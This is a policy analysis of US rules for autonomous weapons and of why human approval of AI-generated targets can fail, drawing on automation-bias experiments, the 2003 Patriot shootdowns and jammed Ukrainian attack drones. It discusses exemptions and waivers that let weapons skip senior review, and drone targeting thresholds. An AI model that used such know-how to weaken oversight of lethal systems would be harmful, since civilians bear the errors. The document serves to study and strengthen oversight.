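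The directive requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This would prohibit a drone from drifting out of its assigned area and continuing to attack, but would allow a very large area or a very long search if the commander intended it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, wants binding limits on both area and duration.

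### Senior review

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. All three must approve each time, so any one of them can stop a weapon. A working group of officials from across the department supports them.

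At the first review, the officials check seven requirements. The design must allow appropriate human judgment, keep engagements within the intended limits, account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, and minimise failures. There must also be plans for testing and for following the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review. The second review also has seven requirements and calls for evidence that the weapon and its training work as planned. By then, a full legal review must be complete, and tests must have shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly.

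Formal development starts after early design work. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, said that it does not cover the science and technology phase. Engineers can therefore build and test an experimental weapon before any senior official has reviewed it. But they cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype, because the directive counts operational use of a prototype as fielding.

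Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or platforms with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

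The last three exemptions apply only to weapons that target materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. Exempt weapons still have to meet the rules on human judgment and testing, and department guidance must require officials to document why an exemption applies.

The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. However, the waiver covers only the senior approvals and the section that sets out their requirements. The duties to design for human judgment, to test and to conduct a legal review appear elsewhere in the directive, so the services must still meet them under a waiver, but without the senior officials' check that they have done so.

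### No ban and no human in the loop

The directive does not ban any type of weapon. An autonomous weapon that targets people is permissible if the reviewing officials approve it and it is lawful. The directive also does not require a "human in the loop", and Allen points out that the phrase never appears in Defense Department policy.

Both campaigners and officers have misread the directive on these points. The campaigners' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (Stop Killer Robots, 2013) took the first version to require a human in the loop and to allow only non-lethal fully autonomous weapons for up to ten years, unless senior officials waived the policy. But officials could approve lethal ones through the ordinary review, without a waiver. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, rejects the description of the policy as a moratorium and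 explains that ten years was the normal lifespan of a department directive. In 2021 a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. Allen replied that the colonel was "simply wrong", and that the directive expressly exempted the applications he thought it forbade.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines or unexploded ordnance. An anti-vehicle mine therefore needs no approval under it. The 2023 version also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which leaves out most software that only advises people.

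### Three systems under the directive

Suppose an operator picks out an enemy truck on a screen and fires a missile at it. If the operator steers the missile by wire or guides it with a laser, the directive does not apply. If the missile homes in by itself, it is semi-autonomous, so it must pass testing and legal review but does not need senior approval. A missile that locks on to a target only after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that its seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. Such a missile could still hit a bus that has just driven into the seeker's field of view.

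An operator sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and then dives on a target, to search a valley for an hour and attack any tank of a certain model that it identifies itself. The weapon is autonomous because a model of tank is not a specific target group, and no exemption applies because it is lethal and is not defending anything. Its developers therefore need approval at both points. They would still need it if the operator had a button to call off the attack, although the weapon would then be operator-supervised.

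The munition needs no senior review if the manufacturer adds a mode in which the operator chooses each truck or tank, and the army intends to use only that mode. It then counts as semi-autonomous, even if its software could still choose targets. The directive forbids combatant commanders to use or modify weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions without specific approval. A commander who later wanted to let the software choose targets would therefore need that approval, and the safeguard depends on commanders requesting it.

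In the third case, software ranks two hundred vehicles and buildings as possible targets, and an officer decides which to pass on for attack. If the software is not part of a weapon system, the directive's rules on interfaces, testing and senior approval do not apply to it, even if the officer accepts every suggestion within seconds. The department's AI principles still call for the software to be reliable and for relevant staff to understand it. The directive would cover the same ranking function if it were built into a drone's control station, since it lists prioritising selected targets among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may automate. Coverage therefore depends on the meaning of "weapon system", which the directive does not define itself, relying instead on the department's general dictionary.

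### What changed in 2023

In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, Defense Department officials attributed the revision to changes in the department and the world and to the requirement to renew directives periodically. Horowitz called the changes relatively minor. Most of the structure of the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) survived, but several changes affect which weapons need review and what the review covers.

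| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on engagements | Time | Time, area and other operational limits |
| Exempt supervised defences | Defence of crewed bases, and onboard defence of crewed platforms | Also networked defence from another location, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |
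| Modified weapons | No specific rule on when a variant needs a new review | New review if algorithms, missions, targets or conditions differ substantially |
| Result of testing and training | Must "ensure" that weapons work as expected | Must give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

The rule on lost communications was a safeguard for ordinary armed drones. Their designers no longer have a specific duty to make sure that a drone cannot choose new targets when it loses communications. A drone deliberately built to do so when the enemy jams its radio would still count as having an autonomous mode, and would need senior review unless another exemption applied.

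The wider exemptions may matter more in practice. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". In enemy territory, almost any weapon on an uncrewed vehicle could count as defending it. Kallenborn gave the example of a robot dog carrying supplies, which could use an autonomous cannon against a nearby tank formation without senior approval so long as it did not target people, even though the tanks would have crews inside. The exemption requires an operator who can intervene, which limits such uses, but that operator may be far away. Paul Scharre, who wrote with Horowitz on meaningful human control in 2015, noted that the people supervising a networked defence system no longer have to be in the same place as the weapon. If the network fails, the weapon may still fire with nobody on site able to stop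 it.

Before the 2023 revision, Allen argued that developers of machine-learning systems retrain them often, and that a full senior review each time could become an insurmountable obstacle. The revised rule on modified weapons partly addresses this by requiring a new review only if retraining changes the algorithms so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. Someone still has to judge whether a change is that large, and Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to training data can significantly alter a model's behaviour.

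### Is the process demanding enough?

Human Rights Watch welcomed the limit on area but called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. It objected that the department still had not defined "appropriate levels" of judgment or said who decides what they are, and that the deputy secretary can waive the review. It wanted prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that lack meaningful human control, whereas the directive allows both with approval. It also noted that the department had deleted several references to "control". An official replied that the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that removing it was "cleaner".

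Human Rights Watch also argues that the new definition of unintended engagement is narrower, because it covers force used "against" unintended targets and might miss indirect harm from a strike on the intended target. This objection is weaker, since the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

Defenders of the directive say its flexibility is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment. A ship shooting down missiles and a drone searching a town do need different arrangements. CSIS says the policy leaves room for weapons that new technology or an enemy's actions might make desirable, but sets a high bar for them. Allen calls the review "incredibly rigorous" and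 counts eleven requirements in the 2012 version. The 2023 version has fourteen.

In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Allen considered it perhaps the strongest proof of the process's rigour that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through. But the lack of attempts does not show that the process would stop a bad weapon. Developers might have avoided review because it was hard, or because their weapons were still experimental, counted as semi-autonomous or qualified for another exemption. Breaking Defense also raised the possibility of waivers. Kahn adds that some leaders in the department treated the unclear process as a barrier to autonomous weapons in general, so confusion may have discouraged developers as much as the requirements did.

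The 2023 revision made the review process easier to follow, with a flow chart and a working group to advise programmes. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought this would give commanders and project managers "a green light". Clearer instructions do not necessarily weaken scrutiny, but when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through the review, an official declined to comment on individual systems. The department sets no single level of human judgment for all weapons because it needs flexibility, but that does not explain why outsiders cannot find out what level officials have accepted.

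### Legal review and reports to Congress

Wood and Hamilton distinguish the senior review from the older legal review of new weapons, which the United States has carried out as a matter of policy since 1974. The senior review determines whether a weapon meets the department's policy on autonomy, while the legal review determines whether anyone could use it lawfully. A separate acquisition directive requires the legal review, so it does not depend on Directive 3000.09. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons that do not go to the senior officials.

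Lawyers reviewing a weapon must consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. A favourable review does not make every later strike lawful. The loitering munition might pass because a commander could use it lawfully in an empty desert, but using it in a town full of civilian vehicles might still be unlawful. The commander would have to judge whether each particular attack was lawful.

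When a weapon goes to senior review, the services must coordinate its legal review with the department's General Counsel. Other instructions can add procedures. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told units to send completed legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to the General Counsel through the legal adviser of the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

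Section 1066 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and section 1061 of the following year's act amended it. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Omar, 2026) refers to both provisions and proposes adding an assessment of human command responsibility to the reports. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a related provision, apparently section 1061, that requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last, and it may include a classified annex.

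These duties give Congress a way to learn whether the department is using the waiver, which the directive alone does not provide. They do not let Congress block a weapon, which could be in use before the notice arrives. Lawmakers have considered going further, and in 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The existing reports cover lethal autonomous weapons, so Congress would not learn from them how often officers reject the targets that ranking software proposes.

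## Why human approval can fail as a check, and what makes it stronger

Even if Congress knew how often officers reject proposed targets, it could not tell whether their review works without also knowing how many proposals are wrong and how many of those the officers catch. Approval reduces mistakes only if the person reviewing can tell bad proposals from good ones and is free to reject the bad ones.

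### How many errors a review removes

Suppose that staff using targeting software nominate 1,000 targets and that 100 of them are wrong, such as family homes labelled as command posts. A reviewer looks at all 1,000, catches 20 of the errors and rejects no valid target. The other 80 errors remain among the 980 approved targets. Review has lowered the error rate only from 10% to 8.2%, even though a person approved every target on the final list.

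This reviewer rejected 2% of the nominations. Someone who rejected 20 at random would have the same rejection rate but would on average remove only two errors, leaving 98 among the 980 approvals, so 10% of the approved targets would still be errors. We therefore cannot tell from a record of rejections alone whether people are refusing the right targets.

Better checking usually takes longer. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 reviews take 5.6 hours, so one person can finish them in a shift. At 30 minutes each, they take 500 hours, and a headquarters would need 63 people working eight hours each to finish them in a day.

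A force can review targets much more carefully and still strike more wrong ones if it also nominates more. If software helped staff nominate 10,000 targets with the same share of errors, 1,000 would be wrong. Reviewers who caught 90% of those would still approve 100 wrong targets, more than the 80 that the weak review let through.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Some reports from Gaza describe reviews of about 20 seconds, a figure the Israeli military disputes. In that time, a person can read an address and glance at an image, and might notice a hospital symbol on the map, but can't find out when an informant last saw the house or whether a family has moved in since.

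Even with more time, reviewers may not check more carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. This can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a house as a target because the software mislabelled it. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software raised no alert, for example by overlooking a school that it did not flag. More accurate software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen nine valid targets for every wrong one has learned that approving is usually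 right.

A careful reviewer may also miss an error when the screen shows only the data that the software used. If the software has matched a radio intercept to the wrong house, an analyst who studies the same intercept and map will probably make the same match, however long the review takes.

The effect on a series of checks is large. Suppose an analyst misses 10% of errors and a second reviewer, a lawyer, also misses 10%. The share that gets past both is

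P(both miss) = P(analyst misses) × P(lawyer misses, given that the analyst missed)

Suppose an analyst and then a lawyer check each target, and each has a 10% chance of missing a wrong one. If their errors are independent, about 1% of wrong targets get past both. Of 100 wrong targets, the analyst misses 10 and the lawyer stops nine of those. If they miss the same targets, all 10 get through, as if the lawyer had not been there. Real checks fall somewhere in between. If the lawyer misses half of what the analyst missed, for example, 5% get through. Adding signatures to an approval form therefore helps much less than it appears to when everyone who signs has read the same summary.

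Finally, a reviewer may spot an error but lack the practical authority to refuse, for example because commanders expect a certain number of strikes. A reviewer who recognises 90 of the 100 errors but feels able to reject only 20 leaves the same 8.2% error rate as one who noticed only 20. Kahn and colleagues note that written procedures can also require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute the resulting errors to the senior people who chose that level of trust, since the operator who follows the procedure may have no bias.

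### Experiments with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

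After answering, most participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

People who knew the least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject but not enough to see its limits. Participants were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds.

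These figures measure reliance, which is not always a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser.

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison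 group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser was well tested as when they were told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the comparison group changed theirs.

This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it does not prove that West Point's training caused the difference. The training was not randomly assigned, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public did. The cadets also scored 77% during practice, compared with 52% for the public, although the adjusted estimate accounts for this. The study did not test errors of omission.

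In both experiments, participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, so they had an answer of their own to defend. An officer who reviews a machine-made list sees the machine's answer first. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often such an officer would defer to it. The survey participants also had no commander waiting for the next strike.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

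During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a human check to prevent a repeat of the first.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the Patriot missile system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. The logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where radar tracks were much easier to misread. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

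That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. After the war the Army was proud of the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and Hawley describes how that pride turned into complacency. In 1992 he urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, but "got nowhere".

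In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot system had to distinguish a few missiles from a large number of aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. When real attacks are this rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of alarms false. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, making nearly a third of its alarms false.

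On 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died. The Patriot system had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

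Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement and that there was no single cause. The Tornado's identification friend or foe equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported a suspected power failure, which the aircrew could not have noticed because the equipment seemed to be working normally. It also listed the Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. The battery was operating on its own, and according to The Register (2004) its inexperienced crew lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

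The identification equipment should have provided a check independent of the radar. But when it failed, the Tornado gave no reply. An enemy missile would not have replied either, so the lack of a reply did not confirm that the classification was right.

Hawley reports that after this shootdown, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Patriot could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

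On 2 April electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries under the battalion's command were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

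A person therefore made the decision that released the weapon, but did not realise it would do so. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A longer pause before the order would have helped only if someone had used it to check the mode. The design made such mistakes more dangerous, because automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none" setting that gave operators few chances to influence what the system did next.

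An Army board recommended officially reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to supervise it and had not accepted that supervising automation is a different job from operating a weapon. A general later described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

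Of the 11 targets US Patriot units engaged in the war, nine were missiles and two were the friendly aircraft, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a third incident, in which a US jet fired on a Patriot radar.

Some of the causes date from long before the war. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces the Patriot shootdowns and other military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. One of these accidents was the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Correcting only the operators would leave such faults in place.

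### Approval at machine speed

Software has since made the preparation of strikes much faster. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. They used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps staff identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it had once taken.

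Much of that saving comes from work that software does well, such as merging reports. Checking a target against fresh evidence is harder to speed up. If each review takes half an hour, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours. That is fifteen minutes each for 2,000 people but 25 hours each for twenty, and the software could produce many more nominations in those 25 hours.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had already drawn attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting. The hearing appears to be the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a House of Representatives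 body, called witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It asked them about gaps in governance and the erosion of meaningful human control.

In a June joint statement included in the commission's record, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in kill chains. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports their argument that a human in the loop cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting and risks becoming a way of "rubber-stamping" killing. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) also raises the concern that speed cuts review time and that deference to software can turn oversight into a formality.

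The arithmetic supports the warning about speed, as long as the number of reviewers does not grow with the number of nominations. The experiments do not fully support the claim that a human in the loop cannot prevent the harm, because most participants did not follow the algorithm when it was wrong, even with only seconds to decide. But this result does not establish how well people would do with hundreds of targets in a row and the machine's answer already on the screen.

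### People also make mistakes without software

Human judgment is not a reliable standard for judging machines. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the author's experience leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

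The decision was wrong even though every source agreed. The snipers and the machine-gun team were looking at the same hillside and both expected the enemy to be near, so their reports were probably less independent than they seemed. Ramos believes software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat.

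In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, although its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice from a machine. Under extreme stress, the crew relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Ding lists the incident among accidents to which the software's development contributed. Both explanations can be true, because correct information may not help a crew if their equipment makes that information hard to use.

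Algorithm aversion was also common in the experiment with cadets. Kahn and colleagues recorded it in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. But they counted every failure to switch to the correct answer as aversion. They acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer, so the true rate of distrust could be much lower.

Remedies therefore have to reduce both kinds of error. Ordering people to distrust software might stop someone from approving a strike on a mislabelled house, but might also lead a crew to ignore a correct warning that an aircraft is civilian. The useful comparison is between people working with the software and the same people working without it, on the same targets. If software reduced wrong nominations from 150 in 1,000 to 100, even a weak review would leave fewer errors than before, unless the force used the time saved to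 nominate thousands more targets.

### Evidence from a separate source

Corroboration is the remedy with the clearest rationale, because a second check is useless if it shares the failures of the first. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to assess the software's output critically and verify it independently.

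The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill that three House members introduced in July 2026, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would rule out using one model to confirm another, but a non-AI source is not necessarily independent. If the software nominated a house because of an informant's report, asking the same informant again would add no new evidence. Drone footage of children going in and out every morning would be a much stronger check, even if software helped to find it.

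A reviewer needs to know whether the second source could have given a different result if the target were wrong. The Cove proposes a similar check, in which the legal officer asks before a strike whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI". In the 2003 shootdown of the Tornado, no independent evidence reached the battery in time. A rule that treated a missing reply as unknown, rather than as a sign of hostility, would at least have avoided counting the same suspicion twice, though it would cause some delay when the threat was real.

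### Minimum times and confidence scores

A minimum review time would prevent the fastest approvals. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a legal minimum of five seconds, subject to waivers. That may be enough to prevent an accidental button press, but it is too short to examine evidence. At five seconds each, one person could approve 1,000 targets in less than an hour and a half. Participants in the aircraft experiments had at least seven seconds to compare a picture with three known features, a far simpler task than deciding whether a house is a command post.

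A longer minimum review time would reduce the advantage of deciding faster than an adversary, which ARI's paper describes. It would suit planned strikes on buildings better than defence against incoming missiles. It would also not force reviewers to use the extra time. The finding that people relied more on advice in harder rounds is only weak support for longer reviews, because those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features. Requiring reviewers to open the underlying evidence and write down what it shows would serve the purpose of the delay more directly.

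Some experimental evidence supports displays that show uncertainty. The cadets relied less on an adviser that was still in testing, which is how people should use such information. But the comparison group largely ignored this information, and both groups saw a general statement about testing. A score for an individual target is harder to interpret. If a model's scores are accurate, about 60 of 1,000 targets scored 0.94 will be wrong. The score may also cover less than the reviewer needs to know. For example, it may give the chance that an aerial is of a certain type, when the reviewer needs to know whether the house beneath it is a command post.

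The Cove suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its score, the model's name and any doubts about the data, and that the commander acknowledge each item by name. This would make warnings harder to miss, although people can recite a checklist without thinking about it. The Cove also proposes that staff flag targets when the model has just changed or the origin of its training data is unknown. The flag would change the paperwork and the later review but would not stop the strike. Adding explanations does not always help either, since the 2025 review found that simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

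### Training

The evidence for training is stronger than for the other human remedies, though weaker than the cadets' results suggest. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, so a short introductory course could make officers more confident without improving their judgment. Practice on cases where the software is wrong would address the problem more directly than lessons on how it works.

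Hawley's account of Patriot also suggests that crews need to practise supervising the system in each mode and taking over from it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways, and that training, procedures and policies influence how far people defer to them. The Navy's approach did not always prevent errors, since the *Vincennes* used Aegis. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes how a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both aircrew ejected safely.

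### Measuring what reviewers catch

None of these remedies measures how many errors a particular team misses. A commander could measure this by putting known false targets into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport X-ray machines similarly add images of weapons to scans of real bags and record whether the screener notices. Targeting is different enough that success at airports does not prove the method would work there, but it would measure how many errors reviewers miss, which matters most in the example of the 1,000 nominations.

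If staff added 50 false targets to the ones a reviewer checks and the reviewer rejected 10, the estimated detection rate would be 20%. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%, but even 34% would show that the review was poor. The false targets would have to resemble the software's actual mistakes, since reviewers may easily spot a target in the middle of a lake but miss a mislabelled clinic. Staff would also need a reliable way to keep the false targets from reaching any weapon, so exercises are a safer place to start than live operations.

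Decision logs are easier to introduce. They can record how long a reviewer had a target open, what evidence they viewed and whether anyone overruled a rejection. The Cove proposes that staff record the model, its confidence score and the evidence used for verification after each AI-derived strike. It also recommends that higher headquarters study these records together. If investigators later establish which strikes hit the wrong target, they can compare the rushed approvals with the slower ones. Without that follow-up, a log shows only that the staff completed each step. A log of the second Patriot shootdown, for example, would have contained the order to bring the launchers to ready, but not the director's belief that nothing would fire.

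Planted targets and logs could also show whether reviewers approve bad targets because they are inattentive or because they are not free to refuse. If reviewers mark a planted target as doubtful in a private assessment but then approve it in the official queue, they have seen the error, and more training in spotting errors will not help. Their commander would have to let their rejections stand without requiring them to persuade anyone first.

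## Weapons that select a target after the operator's last decision

Some weapons select a target after the last human decision, either because a jammer has cut the radio link or because the designers never fitted one. No reviewer can reject that target, because it isn't proposed to anyone before the strike. People decide on a place and a description of the target, and software determines which object the weapon hits.

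### A drone that loses its radio link

A crew might launch a small attack drone towards a road 15 km away, where they expect enemy supply trucks. Before launch, they mark a search area, load images of the terrain and choose which types of vehicle the software should look for. They also choose whether the drone will come home, crash in a field or carry on with the attack if the signal fails. If they let it carry on, they may be making their last decision about the strike before anyone has seen a truck.

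While the link works, a pilot steers the drone using its video feed. Software may outline possible vehicles, and the pilot can dismiss an outline, take a closer look or turn back.

When a jammer near the front blocks a drone's signal, the video freezes and the pilot's commands no longer arrive, so the crew can't correct a mistake. Satellite navigation often fails too. Euromaidan Press, citing the Ukrainian defence ministry, reports that drones then work out where they are by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images.

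An onboard computer now analyses the video. It scores how closely each shape matches the vehicles in its training data and treats any shape that scores above a set threshold as a target. If the developers lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, the drone will attack more trucks half hidden under trees, and probably more tractors.

The drone keeps the shape it is tracking in the centre of its camera image and dives towards it. A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away if a child ran into the road. Without the link, the drone turns away only if its developers trained it to recognise children and programmed it to abort when it detects one.

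### The same truck or a different one

If the pilot marks a truck before the signal fails, the drone only has to follow a vehicle that a person has judged to be a target. If the signal fails earlier, the drone searches the area and attacks the first vehicle that passes the threshold, even though nobody has looked at it. US policy distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in roughly this way.

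The situation also has much less time to change in the first case. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers its last 2 km in 72 seconds. In that time the truck might pull up beside a bus, or its crew might get out with their hands up. A drone that searches for an hour could come across an aid convoy, refugees on tractors, or a truck that the operator's side has captured since launch.

A drone that starts out following the truck its pilot chose can switch to a different one. When the truck drives under trees, the tracking software may lose it and pick up a similar one on the far side. To preserve the pilot's choice, the designers would have to make the drone abandon the attack whenever the software could not confirm that it was still tracking the same truck.

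### How jamming created demand for onboard guidance

Drones that need a continuous radio link work badly in Ukraine because both armies jam the signal. The KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) found that Russian electronic warfare had made traditional systems inadequate and accelerated demand for new technology. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP that AI was "about our survival".

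A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that technicians attach to a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by video. The module helps the pilot recognise an object and lock on to it, then steers the drone for the last part of the flight. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian companies are developing such software separately from the drones so that it fits many models. A software update could therefore make soldiers' existing drones more autonomous.

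In late 2024, one company told The Christian Science Monitor that it had sold more than 15,000 copies of software that completes the flight after a pilot picks the target. Ukraine said at the time that it could build 4 million drones a year, so that was enough software for about 0.4% of them. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) still described pilots flying by hand until the last stretch, when neural networks take over.

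Newer models make the distinction less clear. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat and used by a Ukrainian brigade. The drone can pick out a particular target from a stored database, lock on and attack, with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

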